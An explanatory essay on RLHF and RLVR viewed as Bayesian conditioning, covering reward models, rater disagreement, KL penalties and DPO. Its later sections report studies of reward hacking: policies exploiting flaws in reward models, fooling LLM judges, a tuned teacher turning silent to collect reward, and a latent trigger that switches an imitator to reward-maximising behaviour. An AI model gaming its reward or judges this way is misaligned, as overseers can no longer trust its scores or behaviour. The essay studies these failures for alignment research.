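The original model solves all of the dice problems and most of the graph colouring problems when it gets thousands of attempts, although ProRL seems to have learned both from nothing when the models get only one. Boxnet is the best candidate for a new ability, since the original model is still well behind ProRL after 16,384 attempts. But the original model closely matches ProRL on Boxnet when it gets 32 times as many attempts. It solves 20.9% of the problems with 256 attempts, against ProRL's 21.0% with 8, and 34.5% with 16,384, against ProRL's 34.3% with 512. Reweighting would produce this pattern if it made every rare correct answer about 32 times as likely, which requires a reward gap of only 3.5β.

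Part of that factor may have little to do with reasoning. The checker accepts Boxnet answers only in a particular data format, which the original model often got wrong. Wu and colleagues repaired many of these answers before scoring them, which makes their comparison more favorable to the original model than ProRL's own. They suggest that the remaining gains could come from more reliable formatting and better coordination of steps the model could already perform separately.

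Reweighting may be able to solve even a question that the original model never solved in testing. After 8,192 straight failures, the model's success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700, at the 95% confidence level. Raising that rate to one half takes a reward gap of 7.9β between correct and incorrect answers. Both teams also sampled with a setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, so their samples could not include some answers that the full model can give.

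*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* claims that RLVR can move the boundary if training follows a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems. It counts the boundary as moved when previously unsolved problems become solvable within the same large number of attempts. The formula for the posterior treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so success on easier problems could plausibly make the first success on a harder one more likely. However, a problem could also meet this criterion by going from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 100, which would be a real gain for users but would not show that the ability was absent before.

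These experiments suggest that RLVR in small and medium-sized open models mostly raises the probability of solutions the original model could already produce, with some exceptions on specialised puzzles. They can't establish that the original model lacked an ability altogether, and they don't show what much longer training of larger models would do.

Training on demonstrations seems to extend the range of problems a model can solve more easily than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved clearly more problems than its base model at every k. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with an RLVR method called DAPO on the same starting model and dataset. On Minerva, the starting model solved 63% of the problems within 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model 67% and the DAPO model 55%. With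 one attempt, the DAPO model did better than the fine-tuned model, solving 41% of the problems compared with 36%. Demonstrations already contain the rare solutions, so training does not have to find them by sampling. Developers who want a kind of answer that the reference model almost never gives can therefore change the prior with demonstrations first, then use reinforcement learning to make the answer reliable.

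## What serves as the evidence

The evidence in RLHF starts as a list of choices. For each choice, a rater compared two replies to the same prompt and preferred one. But Bayes' rule requires a weight for every possible text. Developers get these weights by fitting a reward model to the choices and exponentiating its scores, and both steps add assumptions that the choices alone do not support.

### From choices to scores

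The formula given earlier for pairwise choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. For a prompt p, it gives each reply x a strength of exp(r(p, x)) and assumes that a rater choosing between two replies picks each with probability proportional to its strength.

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of fitting a preference model. Developers take a language model, add an output that produces a single score, and fine-tune the network on the recorded choices. If 75 of 100 raters prefer x₁ to x₂, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log 3, or about 1.1. If all 100 prefer x₁, no gap fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better.

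A dataset with one choice per pair records no disagreement about any pair, so the size of the reward gaps depends on how the network generalises across similar pairs and on when training stops. The posterior is very sensitive to these gaps. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1.1 multiplies the odds between two replies by about 60,000, and a gap of 1.5 multiplies them by 3.3 million.

Raters compare only replies to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt can shift by their own constant without changing any predicted choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) groups reward functions that differ only in this way into one equivalence class. They all define the same posterior. Adding c(p) to every score for a prompt multiplies every weight by exp(c(p)/β), and it multiplies that prompt's normalising constant Z(p) by the same factor:

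π0(x | p) · exp((r(p, x) + c(p))/β) / [exp(c(p)/β) · Z(p)] = π0(x | p) · exp(r(p, x)/β) / Z(p)

The constant therefore doesn't affect the posterior, but because it is absent from the data, comparisons carry no information about absolute quality. A rater who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous replies leaves the same kind of record as one who picks the better of two excellent replies, so no number of such choices would show whether any reply to the prompt is acceptable.

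### Why the weight is not a probability

In Korbak's derivation, the weight exp(r(x)) is the probability that a text is acceptable. Bradley–Terry scores can't be read this way because they are defined only up to an additive constant, and changing that constant could turn a weight of 0.5 into 0.005 or 50. Setting the best reply's score to zero fixes the constant and keeps every weight at or below one, but a reply's weight is then the odds that people prefer that reply to the best one, not the probability that it is acceptable.

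The earlier example with four replies shows the difference. Suppose raters compare the replies as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with the logarithm of each reply's acceptability as its score. The weight of reply 3 is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, but a rater would choose it over reply 4 only 47% of the time.

One event does match the formula. A rater picks one reply from a huge pool drawn from the prior, again with probability proportional to strength. As the pool grows, the probability of picking a given reply approaches π0(x) exp(r(x))/Z, which is the posterior at β = 1. Nobody observes this event, because real raters choose between two replies, or among four in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. How they would choose among thousands is an extrapolation. At β = 0.1, the hypothetical rater would also have to be far more consistent than real ones, with score gaps ten times as large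 as those that fit the recorded choices.

### Choosing an event to condition on

Developers who want ordinary conditioning can start from an event and derive the reward from it. The simplest event is passing a yes-or-no test, and conditioning on it gives the filtered model. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a reward that is 1 if a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise. Maximising this reward amounts to conditioning on a cat being in the frame.

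By contrast, a model rewarded for how beautiful people find simulated camera images could respond by imagining a more beautiful world, by learning what this particular rater likes, or by imitating someone who wants the rater's approval. All three could earn the same reward on the rated images, so the reward does not determine which one the model will apply to new images.

For properties that come in degrees, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some yes-or-no property, then using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. At β = 1, this restores the likelihood that Korbak's derivation needs, provided that people can give consistent probabilities. Where such ratings aren't available, Hubinger and colleagues recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two texts can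 change by a factor of at most exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Comparisons can also define an event directly. Draw a rival reply from the prior and ask whether a rater prefers x to it. The probability that x wins is

w(x) = Σ π0(y) · P(x preferred to y)

where the sum runs over all possible rivals y. When both replies come from the prior, each is equally likely to win, so Z is exactly one half and the posterior is 2 π0(x) w(x). Since w(x) cannot exceed one, no reply can more than double its probability.

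In the four-reply example, the chances of beating a random rival are 32%, 64%, 73% and 75%. The table compares the resulting posterior with three others. The last row gives the share of sampled replies that would be acceptable.

| Reply | Prior | Passes a test that only replies 3 and 4 pass | Judged acceptable | Beats one random rival | Beats ten random rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 0.0% |
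| 2 | 30% | 0% | 41.1% | 38.5% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 15% | 75% | 32.9% | 21.8% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 5% | 25% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| Acceptable overall | 36.5% | 82.5% | 59.3% | 46.7% | 73.6% |

Beating one rival is the event closest to what raters observe, at least when developers collect comparisons between samples from the reference model. It is also weak evidence. Conditioning on it lowers the probability of the worst reply only from 50% to 32%, partly because many of that reply's rivals are copies of itself.

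Developers can strengthen the update by requiring several wins, each against a new rival and with a new rater. The weight for k wins is w(x) raised to the power k, and a reply's probability can grow by a factor of at most 2^k. The number of wins then controls the strength of the update, as 1/β does, but is easier to interpret. However, the standard a reply must meet depends on the prior. If the reference model writes badly, a mediocre reply will beat most of its rivals.

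### Uncertainty about the reward function

RLHF involves two inferences with different unknowns. The posterior π* concerns texts, and it takes the reward function as given. But the reward function is itself unknown, and the choices are evidence about it:

P(r | choices) ∝ P(r) · Π P(choice | r)

The product runs over all recorded choices. The Bradley–Terry model is a likelihood in the strict sense here, because it gives the probability of the choices the raters made. Ordinary reward-model training keeps only the reward function that fits best, so other functions that fit nearly as well have no influence on the language model.

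Go and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used the first to select the highest-scoring of up to 256 replies to a prompt. As the number of candidates grew, the first model's score for the selected reply increasingly exceeded the second model's. Some gap is inevitable because the first model made the selection, but the gap's growth shows that the choice of training data strongly affected which replies scored highest.

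Go and colleagues then tried a much more restricted reward model. A prompted language model scored each reply on features such as factuality and readability, and the preference data determined only the 14 weights for combining these scores. The scores from two such models stayed far closer together. In Bayesian terms, the restriction is a strong prior over reward functions, and they describe it as giving the model priors about what determines human preferences.

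It is less clear whether the restriction also leads to better replies. Claude 2 compared the top-scoring reply out of 16 with a random one. On one dataset, the top reply won 74% of the time with the restricted model and 59% with an ordinary reward model built on the same network. On another, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error.

A full Bayesian treatment would keep the whole posterior over reward functions, but this would not automatically make the language model more cautious. Suppose the prior gives replies A and B equal probability, and the comparisons make it equally likely that B scores 2 points more than A or 2 points less. Averaging the scores gives a gap of zero, so each reply keeps its 50% probability. Picking a reward function at random and sampling a reply from the resulting posterior also gives each reply a 50% chance overall, because B has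 a probability of 88% under one function and 12% under the other.

Averaging the exponentiated scores gives a different answer. If A's score is fixed at zero, the average weight of B at β = 1 is (e² + e⁻²)/2, or about 3.8, and B's probability rises to 79% purely because its score is uncertain. But comparisons determine only the gap between the scores, so one could equally fix B's score at zero, and the same evidence would then give A a probability of 79%.

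Averaging the weights therefore makes no sense for Bradley–Terry rewards unless some other information fixes the constant. Subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores, a natural way to build in caution, has the same problem, because developers would first have to choose a reply whose score they treat as certain.

### Disagreement among raters

More comparisons can reduce uncertainty about a reward function that everyone shares, but they can't make people agree. Korbak lists agreement rates from early RLHF projects. Choosing at random between two options would give 50% agreement. Two raters made the same choice 68% of the time in Stiennon et al. (2020) and 72% in Ouyang et al. (2022). Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in Stiennon et al. (2020) and 63% in Bai et al. (2022).

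These rates are weak evidence of the kind of disagreement. Two raters would agree 68% of the time if raters split 80–20 on every pair, but also if 36% of the pairs had an obvious winner and the rest were toss-ups. Stable groups of raters with opposite tastes could produce the same figure.

The Bradley–Terry model treats all disagreement as noise around a single set of scores. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a short reply and 40% always prefer a long one. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is log 1.5, or about 0.41, the same as if every rater chose the short reply 60% of the time. If the prior gives both replies equal probability, the posterior at β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split. At β = 0.1, it gives the short reply 98% probability, so the model rarely produces the reply that 40% of raters prefer.

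Korbak considers the idea of a ground truth for reward models problematic for this reason. He adds that the people who label data may not represent the wider population. He suggests accepting moral uncertainty and averaging over several world-views when training the model. In the example, this could mean using one reward function for each group and mixing the two posteriors, which would keep the 60–40 split even at a very small β.

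In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) aimed instead for replies that few people would object to. They used a few people's votes on a reply to estimate how acceptable people in general would find it. They treated the recorded votes, which are the evidence in RLHF, as a prior and adjusted them with a model fitted to all the replies at once. For emotional-support conversations, they fitted the model to about 17,000 replies, each labelled by two to four experts. They then used its scores to rank candidate replies and trained chat models to favour the higher-ranked ones.

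Wang and colleagues used three chat models. With the strongest, the Bayesian method raised all eight automatic measures of similarity to human-written replies, while training on majority votes lowered all eight. Human judges also estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many people each reply would help. The averages were 2.69 for the original model, 2.76 after training on majority votes and 2.78 with the Bayesian method. These averages come from a random sample of 100 responses, so the difference between the last two is too small to show that the Bayesian step helped.

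Searching for consensus and mixing the groups' posteriors can produce quite different models. A medium-length reply that everybody accepts but nobody likes best would do well under Wang and colleagues' approach, but it would almost never appear in the mixture when β is small, because each group's posterior would concentrate on that group's favourite.

### Typicality bias

Even raters who agree may share a bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, for reasons that psychologists have studied for decades. People like things more after repeated exposure, for example, and find statements that are easy to process more convincing. Since a base model gives familiar text a high probability, they write the learned reward as

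r(x) = r_true(x) + α log π0(x)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here r_true is the real usefulness of a reply, and α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the posterior gives

π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r_true(x)/β) · exp((α/β) log π0(x))

= π0(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x)/β)

The prior thus enters both as the reference model and through the raters. If α equals β, its exponent is 2. In the four-reply example at β = 1, this raises the probability of reply 1, the most common and least acceptable, from 13.7% to 27.7% and lowers the share of acceptable replies from 59% to 46%. When replies are equally useful, the bias favours the more common one. Zhang and colleagues propose this bias as a cause of mode collapse that would persist even with a perfect reward model and perfect training.

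The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The main test used 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also received the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness gave 0.46 and 0.49, respectively.

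In a check of four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check is weaker because it does not hold correctness constant and because GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

The estimates of α can't be put directly into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. With α measured per token, the exponent for a reply of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT). If α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token reply, 1.57 for ten tokens and 1.03 for 200.

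An exponent of 6.7 would turn odds of 3:1 between two equally good answers into about 1,600:1, if the estimate holds for answers much shorter than typical HelpSteer responses. For long texts, the bias would sharpen the prior only slightly unless β were much smaller. The bias seems to better explain why a model keeps naming the same few US states than why one keeps writing the same story.

It is also debatable how much of α is bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, relevance and completeness, all of which make a response more helpful. If base models give clearer writing a higher probability, part of α reflects real quality, and the reward should include it. If developers knew how much of α was bias, they could subtract that multiple of log π0(x) from the reward and restore the exponent to one.

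Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the prompt. They ask the tuned model for several replies with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one reply at a time. When they asked for US states this way, the probabilities the model gave were close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The tuned models evidently retain much of the prior's variety. But the prompt could help regardless of what caused the collapse, so its success is not evidence for typicality bias in particular.

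*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the outputs of fine-tuned models can be either less or more varied than the texts they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning moved diversity towards that of the target texts in both cases. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use raters' choices between replies, so their typicality bias cannot affect it in the same way.

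## Whether closeness to the prior protects against wrong rewards

A strong update can turn a small mistake in the reward into a large change in the model's behaviour, and Korbak sees the prior as a safeguard against this. Reward models, like other neural networks, have adversarial examples, which are inputs that score highly for the wrong reasons. Korbak warns that a language model trained against a reward model can learn to exploit them. He suggests that because human text already reflects people's preferences, staying close to it could keep a model's behaviour understandable to people, keep its reasoning in human concepts and stop it from acting in ways people would find unthinkable.

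The protection from staying close to the prior can disappear abruptly as β shrinks. Suppose that one in a million of the prior's replies exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 2 points more than ordinary replies. By the formula for the posterior, such replies make up 2% of the posterior at β = 0.2 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. The earlier rule for odds implies that an exploit this rare stays rare only while its undeserved advantage is well below 13.8β.

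A cap on the KL divergence gives a looser guarantee, because the divergence is an average over all outputs. With a cap of 10 nats, an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the prior can happen about half the time. The cap keeps rare failures rare only if it is small compared with the negative logarithm of their prior probability.

### Reward over-optimisation

To measure how much harm a wrong reward does, researchers need a true reward to compare it with, and collecting enough human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised GPT-3-style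 language models against the proxies and tracked the scores the gold model gave them.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of KL(tuned model, original model), they fitted the change in gold score with two curves:

Best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

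Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was slower. On the first curve, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence at which it peaked, and on the second, at about 7.4 times.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000 (a divergence of about 6 nats), and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). They also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. One explanation they offer is Bayesian: a larger model is a better prior, while the evidence has the same flaws.

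Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence from the prior, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The exact posterior has the highest proxy reward of any model at its divergence from the prior, so a penalty should raise the proxy reward. In these runs, the extra reward seems to have been mostly error in the proxy.

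Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how far the model moves at each step, so every run was restrained to some extent. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that having some form of KL regularisation probably matters more than whether it is explicit. They added that the proof of convergence to the posterior does not cover early stopping.

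Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements served as a proxy for the true reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned from the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge. The model showed similar reward hacking at penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, earning high scores in ways a stronger judge did not endorse.

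Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the prior chooses among replies without regard to reward. If M is the number of comparisons, p the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt and K the KL budget, the average true reward can rise by at most

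σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many raises it by about 2.3 nats. Beyond that budget, moving further from the prior can't raise the upper bound on the true gain, though the bound alone doesn't imply that the true reward falls.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in Gao's experiments, a reward model took the place of human raters, so the results don't measure any gap between what raters choose and what they want.

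### Heavy-tailed errors

Not every error in the reward does harm. Write the measured reward as r = V + X, where V is the true value of a text and X is the error. The posterior's weight then splits in two:

exp(r/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

If V and X are independent among the prior's texts, the second factor carries no information about V and cancels from V's posterior distribution. True value then has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward and the same β. The errors inflate the scores and increase the KL divergence, but the true value still improves. When V and X are both normally distributed, V's share of the gain in score equals its share of the variance. Gao and colleagues derive the same share and note that errors of this kind cannot explain why their gold scores fell.

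The cancellation requires a finite Z. With independent errors, Z is the prior's average of exp(V/β) times its average of exp(X/β). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The second average is then infinite at every β, so Z is infinite and no posterior exists. The RLHF objective also has no maximum, because its upper limit, β log Z, is infinite.

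Suppose a reply drawn from the prior scores above t with probability 1/t³. A model could copy the prior but raise the total probability of replies scoring above t to 100/t. Those replies would score 1.5t on average.

| Threshold t | Share of replies above t | KL from the prior, in nats | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.7 | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.003 | 150 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.000005 | 150 |

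Raising the threshold produces the same gain with almost no KL divergence. In the last row, all but one in ten million replies follow the prior, so the average true value hardly changes unless V is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can reach any average score at any positive KL divergence in this way. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.003 nats could raise the average by no more than 0.08.

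The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still improve the true value. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. When the divergence is fixed, making rare exploits more extreme can raise the reward more than improving ordinary replies.

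Filtering has the same weakness. Suppose developers keep only texts that score above some threshold. If the error is independent of the true value but has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the kept texts falls back to the prior's average as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extreme true value. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept texts grows without limit as the threshold rises.

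Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, as did the smaller model's on random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that a language model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the prior and gain less than 0.03 points on average.

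This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Because software limits the length of a reply, the number of possible texts is finite and Z can't be infinite. A few texts with sufficiently extreme scores could still receive most of the posterior probability.

Bounding each text's reward rules this out, because it limits the size of the update. Bounding only the average reward does not help, since a model could reach the bound with a few extreme outputs and otherwise copy the prior. Bounds can also introduce errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

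*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) keeps the reward but replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The best model reweights the prior by a power of the reward instead of an exponential, so it is no longer the posterior π*. The change prevents unlimited gains at a fixed budget for many heavy-tailed rewards, but the paper's guarantee does not cover tails as heavy as the one in the table.

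Even a bounded reward can favour bad text if its errors are related to quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this explains Gao's falling gold scores, since the reward models they measured seemed light-tailed. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is usually true, and then give its highest scores to rambling ones. The errors are then largest where the true value is low, so the two factors of the weight are no longer independent.

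Selecting texts for high reward can fail even when the reward's errors average zero at every level of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exact except for texts with true values between −1 and 1, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the reward threshold is high enough, nearly all the texts that pass it are from this middle range and have large positive errors.

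### Priors that imitate people

Korbak treats a text's low probability under the prior as a sign that people would not write it. But a base model only approximates the people who wrote its training data. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why the difference matters.

Pretraining keeps KL(people, base model) small, and the penalty in RLHF keeps KL(tuned model, base model) small. Neither limits KL(tuned model, people). Suppose people never take some action and the base model takes it 0.5% of the time. KL(people, base model) is then only 0.005 nats. If the tuned model is identical to the base model, KL(tuned model, base model) is zero, but KL(tuned model, people) is infinite.

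Better prediction does not remove the problem, because a careful predictor must allow for behaviour it has had no chance to observe. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised Bayesian imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how a trusted person acts. Each program's prior probability halves with every extra bit of length.

Any program that has predicted the person well can be altered by adding the instruction "when event E happens, start doing whatever maximises the reward". If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so the data cannot favour either. The altered program loses weight only for its extra length. If the addition takes 100 bits, the imitator must assign at least a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ share of its probability to the altered behaviour.

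A model tuned by reinforcement learning can wait for E and then adopt that behaviour. Its KL divergence from the imitator is at most 100 · log 2, or 69 nats, however long the behaviour continues. This bound doesn't depend on whether the person would ever act this way. Switching to simple behaviour adds the least divergence, and maximising a reward can be simple to describe even when its consequences are terrible.

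More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The underlying problem is that one probability can express two kinds of uncertainty. A probability of one in a million may mean that a person does something once in a million times, or that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the person always does it. In the second case, a few instances are strong evidence that more will follow, so once a model starts the behaviour, continuing it soon adds little to the model's divergence from the prior.

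Cohen and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy continued a conversation as a student, and a tuned version wrote the teacher's lines. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token transcript.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which scored a neutral 0.5, and the short turns left room for many such rewards. The first empty replies used most of the budget. After that, the base model predicted further silence, so staying silent used little more of it. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the untuned model's transcripts to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

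Roughly speaking, a divergence budget of 10 nats allows a model to adopt a pattern that the base model produces once in 22,000 transcripts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. When transcripts were longer but the total budget was the same, the model was silent at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

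The experiment supports the claim that a tuned model can redirect an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour while incurring only a small KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no one can build, and a real base model might give simple unseen behaviours more or less probability than that imitator does.

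Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 70% and 30%. The imitator takes the first action 70% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and requests help from a person the remaining 20% of the time.

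If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A KL limit relative to the imitator then implies at least as strict a limit relative to the person, which rules out any action the person would never take.

The guarantee requires the system to stop sometimes and ask for help, although the theory implies that it does so less and less often. Staying near human behaviour may also limit how capable the system can become. No one yet knows how to approximate the method at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest a group of models as a possible start, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, since the group might not include an important hypothesis.

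### When the protection holds

Even a prior that imitates people faithfully helps only if it is better than the model that training would otherwise produce. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies checkers that accept some wrong answers. A KL penalty pulls the model towards the base model filtered to answers the checker accepts. This filtered model keeps the base model's mix of right and wrong answers among those accepted. In one experiment, training with little or no penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 undid that improvement and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

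Distance from the prior is also only an indirect sign of where a reward can be trusted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* targets the reward's accuracy more directly, by steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect on the objective. Reward models tended to be more accurate there. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty and kept models from learning to fool the language model that judged their answers to math problems.

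The prior protects the exact posterior from wrong rewards when bad outputs are rare enough under the prior to outweigh the errors in their scores. Independent errors with light tails do no harm at a given β, and a bound on the reward limits the damage from other errors. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a kind of output is guaranteed to stay rare only if its prior probability p is much lower than 1 in 22,000. For a model under a KL cap, the same guarantee requires the total KL divergence allowed to be small compared with log(1/p).

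These conditions keep a model close to the prior, but that keeps it close to human behaviour only if the prior's low probabilities reflect what people rarely do, rather than gaps in what the base model has learned. This is most plausible for familiar requests, where the training data contain many examples of how people respond. In unfamiliar situations, the base model has to extrapolate, and the reward model is also more likely to be wrong because it too was trained on familiar text.

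## Training objectives that approximate the posterior

To train a model to sample texts from the posterior, developers choose an objective whose optimum is the posterior and adjust the network's parameters step by step. Two objectives with the same optimum can produce different models because training stops before reaching the optimum and the network may be unable to match the posterior exactly. Objectives also differ in which texts they need and how much computation they take.

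### Policy gradients with a KL penalty

RLHF usually relies on policy gradients, which lower the reverse KL using texts sampled from the current model. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters raises a quantity fastest. Training moves the parameters in the direction

−∇KL(π, π*) = E_π[ log(π*(x)/π(x)) · ∇log π(x) ]

The term ∇log π(x) is the change that makes text x more probable. The logarithm in front of it sets the size and sign of that change. The logarithm is positive for texts the model produces too rarely and negative for texts it produces too often.

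Putting in the formula for π* gives

log(π*(x)/π(x)) = [r(x) − β log(π(x)/π0(x))]/β − log Z

The bracket is the penalised reward from RLHF, and training doesn't need log Z. Since log Z is the same for every text, it only adds a term of the form c · ∇log π(x) to the gradient, where c is a constant. The average of this term, E_π[c · ∇log π(x)], is zero because it equals c times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always one.

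For the same reason, the training algorithm can subtract a baseline from every reward without changing the average update, and a good baseline makes the updates much less noisy. PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common choice for RLVR, uses the average reward of a group of replies to the same prompt.

Sampling takes the most compute. The average is taken over the current model's texts, so the model has to generate new ones throughout training. A reward model or checker must score each text, and the reference model must compute its probability.

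### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* avoids both the sampling and the separate reward model. It starts by solving the formula for the posterior for the reward:

r(p, x) = β log(π*(x | p)/π0(x | p)) + β log Z(p)

The term with Z(p) is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ( β log(π*(x₁ | p)/π0(x₁ | p)) − β log(π*(x₂ | p)/π0(x₂ | p)) )

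where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training puts the current model π in place of π* and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity β log(π/π0) then serves as the reward.

For each recorded pair of replies, the software computes each reply's probability under the current model and the reference model. The model generates no replies during training, so training takes about as much compute as supervised fine-tuning. Training reduces the forward KL divergence from the raters' choice frequencies to the predicted ones. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons cover every possible reply, this divergence is zero only when the trained model equals the posterior.

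Human comparisons cover very few of the possible replies. Suppose the reference model gives replies x₁ and x₂ a probability of 10% each, and raters prefer x₁ by three to one. At β = 0.1, a perfect fit makes x₁ about 59,000 times as probable as x₂. A model that gives x₁ nearly 20% can match this ratio, and so can a model that gives x₁ 1% and moves almost everything else to replies no rater has seen. Both models have the same loss on this pair. With policy gradients, the model would at least sample some of the unseen replies and the reward model would score them, though the scores could be wrong.

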